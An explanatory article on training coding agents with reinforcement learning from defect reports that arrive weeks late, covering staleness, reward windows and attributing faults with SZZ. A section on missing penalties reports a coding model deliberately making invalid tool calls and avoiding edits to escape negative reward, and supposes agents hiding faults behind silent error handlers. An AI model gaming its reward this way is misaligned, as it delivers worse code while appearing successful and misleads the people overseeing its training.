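# Late Defect Reports as Training Feedback for Coding Agents Whose Policy Has Since Changed

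## What happens between an agent's change and the penalty for its defect?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits a patch, a set of edits for the project to accept. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program assigns the result a numerical reward, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. For software tasks, the reward usually comes from tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as a reward of 1 for a patch that passes every test and 0 for any other patch.

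Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and some of these surface only when a user runs into them, weeks after the change is merged into the project's shared code. A team could feed the user's complaint back into training as a negative reward for the agent run that produced the change. By then, though, the model has been updated many times, other people have edited the code, and nobody may know for sure whose edit caused the fault. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on real defect reports that were weeks old. Research on training with old data has mostly used mathematics problems and coding tasks that a program can grade at once, so applying its results to a six-week-old bug report is an inference.

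### A double charge

In this invented example, a shop's checkout sometimes fails because the connection to its payment provider drops. On day 0, a developer asks the agent to make the checkout more reliable. The agent adds a retry that sends the payment request once more if no answer arrives.

If no answer arrives, the request may never have reached the provider, or the provider may have charged the card and the reply got lost. In the second case, the agent's retry charges the customer again because it has no idempotency key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a page of developer documentation, describes this key as a unique string that the shop's code sends with a request. The server saves the result of the first request under that key and returns the same result to any repeat, without performing the operation again.

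The project's tests use a fake provider that refuses the first request and accepts the second, so they never simulate a lost reply. Every test passes, the agent's run receives a reward of 1, a training step uses that reward, and a reviewer merges the change. On day 12 a colleague moves the function to another file while tidying up. On day 27 another colleague raises the number of retries from one to three because of checkout errors. On day 42 a customer reports being charged twice for one order.

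### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A language model's actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it writes one after another. A trajectory is the full record of one run. In the coding setting of *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a trajectory contains the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the tools returned, and it ends in a patch that a test suite marks as passed or failed.

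Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most of this training, turn that mark into a change of weights:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\tau$ is the trajectory, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after everything before it, $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely. The advantage, $A(\tau)$, is how much better or worse the trajectory scored than some baseline. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula adds logarithms because the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of many probabilities. The tools'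 factors in that product do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient, and training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote.

In outline, the procedure samples a trajectory, scores it, and raises or lowers the log-probability of its tokens in proportion to the advantage.

Liufu and colleagues use the average score of the other attempts at the same task as the baseline. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the checkout task and six pass. For a passing attempt, the other seven average 5/7, so its advantage is about 0.29. For a failing attempt, the other seven average 6/7, so its advantage is about −0.86. The method then divides each advantage by the spread of the other attempts' scores. Each of the model's tokens in a trajectory normally receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the payment call or to a command that listed files.

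Suppose that only two of the six passing attempts included an idempotency key. All six still get the same positive advantage, so the update makes retries without a key more likely along with the safe ones. If all eight attempts had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Xu and colleagues give more weight to tests that fewer patches pass, and they score stages of a run separately. Neither refinement would help here, because no test in the suite checks for the fault. The late report is worth using because it is the first evidence in training that distinguishes the two kinds of retry.

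A merged change in a live project usually comes from a single run, not a group of eight, so the team has to choose the size of the reward some other way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the rewards that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses for its autocomplete model. An accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but the same principle applies to defects. If a merged change gets 1 and a later defect report adds −10, the expected reward for making the change is positive only when the chance of a report is below 10%. These rewards affect a model's behavior as intended only while the model that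 receives the penalty still makes the choices that led to it.

### On-policy, off-policy and stale

The formula requires trajectories produced by the current policy, because it estimates how to raise that policy's average reward over the trajectories it produces. Training on such trajectories is called on-policy, while training on trajectories from an older version or another model is called off-policy. Jackson and colleagues point out that every update immediately makes the existing samples off-policy, and that Cursor has to deploy the new model to users to get fresh ones.

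In practice, hardly anyone meets the condition exactly. Lambert notes that waiting for perfectly fresh data slows training a great deal, so developers let some processors generate trajectories while others update the weights, and accept slightly old data. The behaviour policy is the version that generated the trajectory, and the current policy is the version in training when the reward arrives. In the checkout case, the behaviour policy is the day-0 model and the current policy is the day-42 model.

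Old data is most dangerous when the reward is negative. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards of +1 and −1. Training on positive trajectories can settle on a policy that imitates them, but training on negative ones has no such stopping point, because a model can always make a bad run less probable, and continuing to do so can wreck the model. On-policy training limits the damage because an improbable run rarely turns up in new data, whereas a stored run turns up as often as the trainer loads it. By that reasoning, using the double-charge report once is a fairly small hazard, and training repeatedly on a growing archive of old penalties is a larger one.

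Staleness, the usual measure of how old such data is, counts the model updates between the behaviour policy and the current policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) averages staleness over tokens, since the weights may change in the middle of a long run. It also separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while the finished trajectory waits for the trainer. If a run generates the first half of its tokens with version 100 and the second half with version 102, then enters training at version 105, its staleness is 4, with 1 from generation and 3 from waiting.

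A late defect report loosely resembles an extreme case of the waiting that Li and colleagues study, but the cause is different. Trajectories in the systems they study wait because the trainer has a backlog, whereas the checkout trajectory waits because nobody yet knows that anything went wrong.

The number of updates in 42 days depends on the team. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, and that user feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor wants that speed because it keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. A team that kept up that pace throughout would ship about 200 new versions between day 0 and day 42.

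Knowing that a model is two hundred versions old doesn't tell us how differently the current one behaves. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the gap between two versions' weights is the sum of all the updates in between, each multiplied by its learning rate (the step size). Many small updates, or updates that partly cancel, can therefore move the weights less than a few large ones in the same direction. Li and colleagues also check behaviour, by having a newer version rescore tokens that an older one wrote and measuring how far the log-probabilities have moved. For a six-week-old penalty, that check is more useful than the version number.

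### What has changed by day 42

The policy change complicates the training step itself. A trainer can still load the checkout trajectory and compute its gradient, but the update now makes the current model less likely to repeat a run from an older one. The current model may have learned to add idempotency keys, so the penalty falls on something it rarely does. Or it may have switched to another payment library and still omit the key, so the old tokens are rare but the fault is as common as before. Importance weights, which compare a trajectory's probability under the old and current policies, address part of this problem.

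A reward of −1 on day 42 does not undo the update from the reward of 1 on day 0, even though the two numbers add up to zero. The first reward changed the weights as they stood on day 0, and the same trajectory generally has a different gradient at the day 42 weights.

The code has changed too. This matters little for the stored trajectory, which contains the parts of the files that the agent read and wrote at the time, but it matters when someone wants to run the code again. Suppose a developer writes the missing test, with a fake provider that charges the card and then drops the reply. Running it on the code from day 42 tests the work of three people at once. To test the agent's change alone, the developer needs a snapshot of the repository from day 0, including its code, dependencies and tests. New attempts at the task need the same snapshot for their scores to be comparable with the original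 run's. Liufu and colleagues restore the repository to its original state before each new attempt, which is easy when the attempts are part of one training run. Six weeks later, restoring it depends on whether anyone kept the old versions.

The team also has to work out who caused the fault, because the answer affects the advantage, the one number in the formula that decides the direction of the update. The tests on day 0 judged a single patch in a single state of the repository. The customer's complaint on day 42 is about the running shop, where a colleague has since raised the number of retries from one to three. With one retry, the code charges twice only if the first request succeeds and its reply gets lost. With three, the first request can also fail outright, the second can charge the card and lose its reply, and the third can charge the card again. The agent's original code would never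 have sent that third request, so this double charge needed both the missing key and the colleague's higher retry count. Alternatively, the customer may have pressed the button twice. If the agent's change was sound and the team blames it anyway, the advantage has the wrong sign and training discourages good work.

The available records further skew blame toward the agent. The two colleagues edited by hand and left no trajectory, so the agent's run is the only one a trainer can penalise. A team that wants to turn every complaint into a training signal will find it easiest to blame the agent, whether or not it caused the defect.

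### Why staleness is not discounting

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards that arrive late within an episode, which is a single run from task to outcome. It does not apply to the six-week delay, which falls outside the episode. A reward that arrives k steps after an action is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ at 0.99, a test failure thirty tool calls after a bad edit counts against that edit at about 74% of full strength. According to Lambert, training from human feedback almost always uses a γ of 1 because the reward applies to a whole answer, but he expects that discounting may matter again for agents that take many real steps.

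The checkout episode ended on day 0. A team could extend discounting to calendar time at, say, 2% a day, which would shrink a penalty of −1 on day 42 to about −0.43. The update would be less than half as large but have the same direction, so it would still lower the probability of the same old tokens in a model that may no longer write them. The discount would also give the agent a poor incentive, because it would reduce the penalty for faults that take longer to surface, even though a double charge costs the customer the same on day 42 as on day 2.

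Delay alone also does not determine staleness. If a team freezes its model for those 42 days, the checkout trajectory is still on-policy when the report arrives, with a staleness of zero. If the team instead updates its model every five hours, the trajectory is stale by the same evening.

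## How late do defect reports arrive, and what is lost by not waiting for them?

In ordinary software projects, defects typically take weeks or months to be found and fixed, and some take years. Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured this delay in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, using records from ten open-source projects from 2003 to early 2018. They used an automated method to trace each bug fix back to the change presumed to have caused the fault, then counted the days between the two. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years.

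The table shows how long each project took to fix a quarter, half and three quarters of its recorded defects. The last column converts the median delay into model versions, assuming a team ships one every five hours, the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues report for Cursor's Composer.

| Project | A quarter fixed within (days) | Half fixed within (days) | Three quarters fixed within (days) | Versions shipped in the median delay |
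|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 139.5 | about 70 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | about 140 |
| Fabric8 | 5 | 40 | 153.5 | about 190 |
| Broadleaf | 5 | 43 | 285.5 | about 210 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | about 470 |
| Neutron | 30 | 103 | 272 | about 490 |
| NPM | 22 | 113 | 363.5 | about 540 |
| JGroups | 10 | 117 | 592 | about 560 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | about 960 |
| Spring Integration | 75 | 416.5 | 1,030 | about 2,000 |

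Brackets has the shortest median, yet a quarter of its defects took more than 139 days.

These figures run until the fix, so they overstate the reporting delay, which is the time from merging a change to the report of a defect in it. Repairs can be slow. *SoK* (2026), a study of how bugs in operating-system kernels get found and fixed, reports a median of 35 days from the first observed crash to the fix, a mean of 138 days, and more than a year for 13% of the bugs. The median was 111 days for hangs and stalls, whose symptoms tend to appear far from their cause, and 15 days for data races. But the figures for the ten projects leave out all defects still unfixed when the records ended, including some of the slowest.

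Defects look much more recent when their age is measured in changes rather than days. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *BISCEPTER*, collected 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database, and located the change that introduced each bug in the project's history at the time of the report. Half of these changes lay within the most recent 0.69% of that history, though in a history of 200,000 changes that is still about 1,400. The data also include only reports whose discussion named the change responsible, and developers may find it easier to name a recent one.

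### What the data on AI-written code can tell us

These projects mostly predate coding agents. The largest body of data on AI-written code comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which examined 302,579 changes by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. The study ran static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each change, then looked for each new issue in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 issues tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

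Those issues are all warnings from analysis tools, and none began as a report of a failure. Of the issues that the assistants introduced, 89.3% are code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% are correctness issues and 4.7% are security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 85.9% of the warnings to be real issues. A tool of this kind would probably not flag the double-charging checkout code, because the retry is valid code and the fault lies in what it omits.

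How long a defect lasts varies widely from case to case. In ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote an error handler that silently discarded every failure to load a file, and a fix followed within hours. In Firecrawl, Devin passed a variable that did not exist, which crashed the program whenever that code ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Another change by Devin, from December 2024, made a web request with no time limit, so the program could wait forever for a server that never answers. That code was still in place when Liu and colleagues checked.

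Waiting longer may not reveal the remaining issues. The share of issues still present was 21.3% among those less than three months old and 22.8% among those more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the older group should have far fewer left. One explanation is that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, although the two groups also contain different projects and different versions of the assistants. An issue can also disappear without having bothered anyone, if a developer deletes the code for another reason.

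*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) comes closer to measuring real failures. It checks whether pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before merging, are later repaired by other pull requests. Within the same project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) as another had 6.1 times the odds of being followed by a verified fix. The study counts only fixes that arrive within 30 days.

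A cut-off like that makes defects seem to surface sooner than they do. Suppose that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so that an unreported defect's chance of being reported on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has gone unnoticed. About 21% of all reports would then arrive in the first week. A study that stopped after 30 days would miss the later reports and find 33% of its reports in the first week, and a study that stopped sooner would find an even larger share.

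### Why Cursor keeps its loop short

Each cycle of Composer's training starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns their responses into rewards, calculates new weights, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Cursor's autocomplete model had an even shorter cycle in September 2025, when Jackson and colleagues put the time to release a version and collect data for the next one at 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, 42 days would produce 500 to 670 versions, compared with about 200 at Composer's pace.

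A fast loop keeps the data nearly on-policy, which Jackson and colleagues want for two reasons. First, the reward signal is noisy even when the data are fresh, so each update already needs a large batch, and older data would make the problem harder. Second, older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. Cursor gives these as reasons for its design but has not published a comparison with a slower loop. Experiments are needed to determine how many versions of lag a training run can tolerate.

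A fast training loop can only use feedback that arrives quickly. Cursor reported that, in a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both measures are useful, but the checkout change would have done well on both, because the developer who asked for it got working code, kept it, and had no reason to complain.

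Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. It therefore expects less feedback, but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work. A complaint like the double charge would still arrive weeks after the user's verdict.

### Silence does not mean the code is sound

When no defect report has arrived for a change, a trainer has to decide what to record. Researchers who predict defects have dealt with this problem for years. They train classifiers to sort new changes into risky and safe ones, using records of which past changes turned out to be faulty. Those records are always incomplete for recent changes, because a defect may be found soon after the change is made or long after everyone has assumed it was clean. The field calls this delay verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022) credits Tan and colleagues with showing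 that researchers who ignore the delay can misjudge how well their classifiers work, because they train them on labels that nobody would have had at the time.

Cabral and colleagues wait up to 90 days before labelling a change for training. If someone finds a defect in that time, the change enters training as faulty straight away. Otherwise, it enters as clean when the 90 days end. If a defect turns up later, the change goes through training again with the corrected label. They chose 90 days as a compromise. A longer wait gives more accurate labels, but the project may change in the meantime, and the examples may no longer resemble new changes.

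Some arithmetic shows how little a short silence proves. Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect that someone will eventually report, and m the mean delay in days. With exponential delays, the chance that a change is defective after t days without a report is

$$P(\text{defect}\mid\text{no report by day }t)=\frac{p\,e^{-t/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-t/m}}$$

If p is 0.2 and m is 30 days, a week without a defect report lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to 16.5%. The chance falls to 5.8% after 42 days without a report and to 1.2% after 90. In a project with Nova's median delay of 97 days, which corresponds to a mean of about 140, the chance is still about 12% after 90 days without a report.

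Advertisers have a similar problem, since a person who clicks on an ad today may buy the product weeks later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, fitted one model for whether a click would lead to a purchase and another for how long the purchase would take. A recent click without a purchase then counts as undecided, not as a failure. A team could treat a recently merged change the same way, giving it partial credit that grows with each week without a defect report.

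Defect classifiers and advertising models can use old examples more easily than a coding agent can. A classifier is trained to recognise faulty changes regardless of who wrote them, so an old change with a corrected label is still a valid example. A policy-gradient update treats the change as a sample of the model's behaviour, but after 200 versions the change may no longer represent that behaviour well.

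The lag also distorts comparisons between model versions. In the Camel project, the share of changes labelled as faulty fell from around 40% at the start of the record to below 10% at the end. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the software may have become more reliable as it matured, or that people may have found defects more quickly in the early years. Similarly, a team that sees fewer defect reports for last week's model than for one from three months ago can't easily tell whether the model has improved or its changes have just had less time to draw reports. The team can make the comparison fairer by counting only the reports that arrive within the same number of days after each merge.

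Looking at whether the code survives does not help much either. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories, to see whose lines developers modified sooner. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. Only 3 did after accounting for lines in the same repository often changing together. Modification is also a poor stand-in for failure. In the checkout example, two colleagues edited the agent's function for reasons unrelated to the missing key, and the defect remained.

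### A seven-day reward window

A reward window is the period after a change when the training system still accepts feedback on it. An invented example shows how a short window affects incentives.

Suppose an agent can do a task carelessly or carefully. Careless work has a 0.2 chance of causing a defect, which counts as a loss of 1. Careful work prevents the defect but adds a loss of 0.05 in time and computing, which the agent's reward reflects immediately. The average loss is 0.2 for careless work and 0.05 for careful work, so the agent should be careful.

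Now let the delays be exponential with a mean of 30 days, and close the window after seven. The chance that a defect shows up in time is

$$1-e^{-7/30}\approx 0.208$$

The average penalty for careless work that reaches the trainer is therefore 0.2 × 0.208, or about 0.042. That is less than the 0.05 the agent loses by taking care, so training favours carelessness. The trainer never receives about four fifths of the penalties, although no individual reward punishes good work.

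In this example, training starts to favour care once the window includes more than a quarter of the defects, which takes 8.6 days. For other patterns of delay, the window has to be longer than the time a quarter of the reports take to arrive. The first column of figures in the table roughly shows how that time varies, although it counts days until the fix, not until the report. By that measure, seven days would be enough in Brackets, Camel, Fabric8 and Broadleaf but too short in the other six projects, and Spring Integration would need 75 days.

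The trainer can correct the average penalty without waiting longer by dividing each observed penalty by the chance of observing it. Each defect reported within seven days then counts as 1/0.208, or about 4.8 defects. Out of 100 careless changes, 20 are defective and about four of those are reported in time. At 4.8 each, those four reports count as roughly 20 defects, which brings the average penalty for careless work back to about 0.2. This corrects for missing reports but not for the difference between the model that wrote the change and the model in training, which importance weights address.

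The correction becomes unstable when the chance of observing a defect is tiny. With a one-hour window, about the time in which Composer gets its feedback, the trainer would see 0.14% of these defects and would have to count each one about 720 times. A batch of 1,000 careless changes contains about 200 defects, but about three quarters of such batches would produce no reports within the hour. Most updates would therefore not penalize carelessness, and occasionally a single run would receive an enormous penalty. The average is correct over a very large number of batches, but the correction cannot account for defects that have no chance of appearing within the window, such as a fault in code that runs only at the end of the tax year.

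The correction also fails if the team doesn't know how long reports take. Suppose the team assumes a mean delay of 30 days when the true mean is 150. A seven-day window then catches about 4.6% of the defects, and multiplying each by 4.8 gives an average penalty of 0.044. That is again too small to keep training from favoring careless changes, despite the correction. To estimate the true delays, the team has to follow at least some changes for months, so it can't entirely avoid waiting.

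A penalty can be correct on average and still be wrong for each kind of defect. Suppose half of all defects are reported within a day and the other half after six months. A seven-day window catches only the first half, so the trainer doubles every penalty to get the right total. The model then gets twice the proper penalty for the early-reported defects and none for the late ones. To fix this, the trainer would need to know how likely each kind of defect is to be reported within the window, and it has no examples of the late kind from that window.

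### Late reports concern different defects

Defects reported late are likely to be less obvious than those reported early. A developer hears about a crash on start-up within minutes. A double charge happens only when a reply is lost, and the developer hears about it only if a customer checks the statement and someone at the shop takes the complaint seriously. A team that trains only on early reports will therefore mostly penalise obvious faults.

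An experiment with much shorter delays shows how easily such a difference in content can be mistaken for an effect of age. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which an old version of the model keeps generating long answers while training moves on. Across all the records, answers from the current version passed 58.9% of the time and answers from one version earlier passed 55.6%. Differences in problem difficulty could produce this gap even if age had no effect, because harder problems need longer answers, and longer answers are more likely to finish after an update. Answers from the earlier version had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for those from the current version.

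When Hu and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty, the gap in pass rates between fresh and stale answers nearly disappeared. On the hardest problems, 10.9% of fresh answers and 11.3% of stale ones passed, and on the easiest, 86.6% of both did. The fresh data had looked better because they included more easy problems, 46% against 40%.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues measured difficulty by pass rate, which is also the result they were comparing. Groups of similar difficulty will therefore have similar pass rates whatever the cause. The difference in length supports their explanation better, since it doesn't depend on how they formed the groups.

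Suppose a team finds that penalties from week six improve its model less than penalties from week one. The delay might be the cause, but the week-six reports might also concern subtler faults that are harder to learn from regardless of the delay. To separate the two effects, the team could take one kind of defect, hold back some of the early reports for five weeks, and compare the results with those from early reports used immediately.

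### What a model does with missing penalties

In the invented example, the gap in the penalties raises the careless agent's score whether or not the agent has information about the seven-day limit. Cursor found two such gaps in Composer's live training.

In the first case, Jackson and colleagues had been discarding every example in which the model, Composer, made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because discarded examples could not bring a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor describes these calls as deliberate. The team fixed this by keeping the examples and giving them a negative reward.

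In the second case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer changed, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by making no edit. It began to ask clarifying questions where an edit would have been risky. Some of those questions were presumably useful, and Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

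Both cases show that a production coding model can shift toward behaviour that a gap in negative feedback leaves unpenalised. A short reward window creates the same kind of gap, as does a filter that drops stale negative examples, whatever the reason for using it. Neither case involved defects that surface late, however. The missing penalty belonged to the same interaction, and Cursor could see the change in behaviour within its normal monitoring.

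A window might also reward code that hides its faults, though no published experiment appears to have tested this. For example, if a defect causes a visible crash and is reported after three days on average, a seven-day window catches it 90% of the time. If the agent wraps the same code in a handler that silently discards errors, the crash disappears and users notice only that some records are missing. If that raises the average delay to 60 days, the window catches the defect only 11% of the time. The second version then gets a higher average reward, even though it is worse for the user. Such handlers are already common. Liu and colleagues found 41,374 cases of handlers that catch errors too broadly in AI-written code, more than of any other issue.

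## Who caused the defect once others have changed the code?

A customer who reports a double charge does not know which commit introduced the fault, so someone else has to find that commit before a trainer can penalise it. Researchers usually automate this search with SZZ, a method named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005.

SZZ works backwards from the commit that fixed the defect, which it can recognise by a bug number in the commit's message. It takes the lines that the fix deleted or changed and finds the earlier commit that last touched each of them, a lookup that the version-control program Git provides as `git blame`. It suspects those earlier commits of introducing the defect. A penalty that relies on SZZ therefore can't be applied until the defect has been repaired as well as reported.

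Suppose a developer repairs the checkout on day 43 by adding an idempotency key to the payment request and lowering the number of retries from three back to one. By default, `git blame` doesn't follow a function that someone has moved into another file, so it attributes the payment line to the colleague who moved it while tidying up on day 12. It attributes the retry limit to the colleague who raised it on day 27. SZZ therefore returns these two commits and misses the agent's. Neither colleague left a trajectory, so training receives no penalty. If the first colleague had asked the agent to do the tidying, training would have penalized the agent for a harmless move.

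Small differences in the history change the answer. If an automatic formatter had split the payment line in two on day 35, the search would have stopped at the formatter's change. If the developer had fixed the fault only by adding a line, the search would have had no old line to trace.

Later variants of SZZ deal with some of these problems. AG-SZZ ignores blank lines and comments, MA-SZZ skips merges, and RA-SZZ skips refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, *AgentSZZ*, 2026). RA-SZZ might skip the day-12 move and reach the agent's commit, but it works only on Java. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent suspect, here the colleague's commit that raised the retry count.

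None of this helps when the fault and the fix share no lines. In Linux kernel data cited by Lyu and colleagues, 17.47% of fixes only add lines, and in another 7.20% of cases the fault lies in a different file from the fix. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from the same kernel study, in which more than 13% of faulty commits share no file with their fix. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update the code that calls it. The fix then changes the call, but the renaming caused the fault.

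### How often the search finds the right commit

Precision is the share of suspected commits that introduced the defect, and recall is the share of defect-inducing commits that the method finds. In training, low precision means that some commits are penalized for defects they didn't introduce, and low recall means that some defect-inducing commits go unpenalized.

Recent methods use language models. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) has a model assess the suspect commits from `git blame`. AgentSZZ gives an agent five search tools and up to 15 turns, and instructs it to consider whether the bug would exist without a given commit. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only the repository, the fix and a short prompt. In 79.7% of its runs, it searched the history and then inspected individual commits, and `git blame` made up only 1.3% of its Git commands. A run took about 50 seconds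 and cost about 17 cents.

The Java figures below come from Kondo and colleagues, and the Linux figures come from Lyu and colleagues. The two studies used different language models, so comparisons within a column are fairer than comparisons across columns.

| Method | Precision, 79 Java fixes | Recall, 79 Java fixes | Precision, 1,500 Linux fixes | Recall, 1,500 Linux fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
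| Basic SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.452 | 0.578 |
| R-SZZ | 0.536 | 0.468 | 0.583 | 0.448 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.622 | 0.591 | 0.628 | 0.552 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| Claude Code | 0.767 | 0.776 | – | – |

In both sets, more than half of the commits that basic SZZ flags did not cause the defect. Recall is also poor where several commits contributed to one defect. On five Apache projects, which average 1.46 defect-inducing commits per fix, AgentSZZ found only 45% of the defect-inducing commits because it tends to name just one per fix.

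Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 Java cases in which Claude Code disagreed with the reference answer at least once. Claude Code was wrong in six, the reference was wrong in seven, and nine were ambiguous. After they corrected four labels and dropped the other twelve doubtful cases, Claude Code's precision rose to 0.936 and its recall to 0.940.

A training team should not count on that higher figure, because it can't drop its ambiguous cases so easily. In four of the nine, an earlier commit had introduced a dormant fault and a later one had triggered it, much as the higher retry count did in the checkout. The dataset also contains only fixes whose developers had named the commit at fault in the message. The researchers removed those clues before the test, but a developer had still been able to identify the commit in every case.

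### Faults from outside the code

SZZ assumes that some commit in the project caused the defect. Researchers call such bugs intrinsic, and call a bug extrinsic if its cause lies outside the project's code history. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) lists three sources of extrinsic bugs: the software's runtime environment, its requirements, and third-party libraries.

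Suppose the payment provider recognised repeated requests for the same order until day 30. The agent's retry was safe when it was merged. The developer would still fix the fault by adding a key to the shop's code, so SZZ would have a line to trace and return a suspect as usual.

In *InEx-Bug*, Wright, Chen and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) manually classified 377 issues from 103 JavaScript packages. They found 105 intrinsic bugs, 37 extrinsic bugs, 222 issues that were not bugs (such as questions and feature requests) and 13 they could not classify. About a quarter of the bugs were extrinsic, compared with 9–21% in earlier work on other projects. Maintainers closed 28% of the resolved extrinsic bugs by changing their own code, and each of those changes could lead SZZ to a commit that did not cause the bug.

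Language models can help screen the reports, but they struggle most with extrinsic bugs. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested six models on 428 hand-labelled reports. With prompts alone, the models misclassified extrinsic bugs most often, 50.6% of the time. The best system assessed separately whether a report described a real bug and where the bug came from. It classified 82.7% of all reports correctly but still missed about a quarter of the extrinsic bugs.

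Wrong blame of this kind has already harmed simpler models that predict defects. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, found that extrinsic bugs resemble changes without bugs, so a model trained on them partly learns to flag sound code as risky. Gupta and colleagues reported that excluding extrinsic bugs changed these models' performance by up to 16 percentage points on a standard measure of how well they rank risky changes above safe ones. No comparable experiment on a coding agent's policy appears to exist.

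### What would a fair penalty be?

The advantage compares a run with a baseline, which suggests that a fair penalty reflects how much more harm the agent's change caused than another reasonable solution would have under the same later events.

If the agent's single retry was enough to cause the double charge, the run should get the full penalty. If the shop decides on day 30 that it must ask customers before any second attempt, the penalty should be zero, because no agent could have anticipated the new requirement. A changed dependency falls between these cases. The agent's choice made no difference if the provider's change would have broken every solution, but some penalty is fair if careful solutions would have included a key anyway because the provider's documentation recommended one.

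The raised retry count is harder, because the agent and the colleague both contributed. Suppose that, per 100,000 orders, the missing key causes two double charges with one retry and six with three retries, and that code with a key causes none. Including the key would have prevented all six, and leaving the retry count alone would have prevented four. Blaming each party for everything it could have prevented adds up to ten double charges, though only six happened. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the harm each party adds over the possible sequences in which they could have acted. It assigns four double charges to the agent and two to the colleague.

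For training, the shares don't have to add up to the total, because the purpose is to improve future choices. If colleagues often raise retry limits, the full six is a reasonable estimate of the harm from leaving out the key. If nobody could have expected what this colleague did, a better estimate is the two that the agent's code would have caused by itself.

### What happens to agents' code after the merge

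How often later edits confuse the search depends on how much of the agent's code they touch. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. Averaged over pull requests, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the lines in agents' pull requests and 34.5% of those in people's. At any given time, agents' lines were modified at about 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same repository. Half of the lines that changed did so within about 40 days.

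Most of an agent's lines are therefore still intact when a defect report arrives six weeks later, which helps line tracing. But more than 80% of the files agents had worked on received later edits. An edit to nearby code can make a correct line faulty, and `git blame` will still return the person or agent who last changed that line.

The comparison between agents and people is less certain. In a November 2026 reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of it. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would produce. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on how they measured, and no comparison within repositories found a difference.

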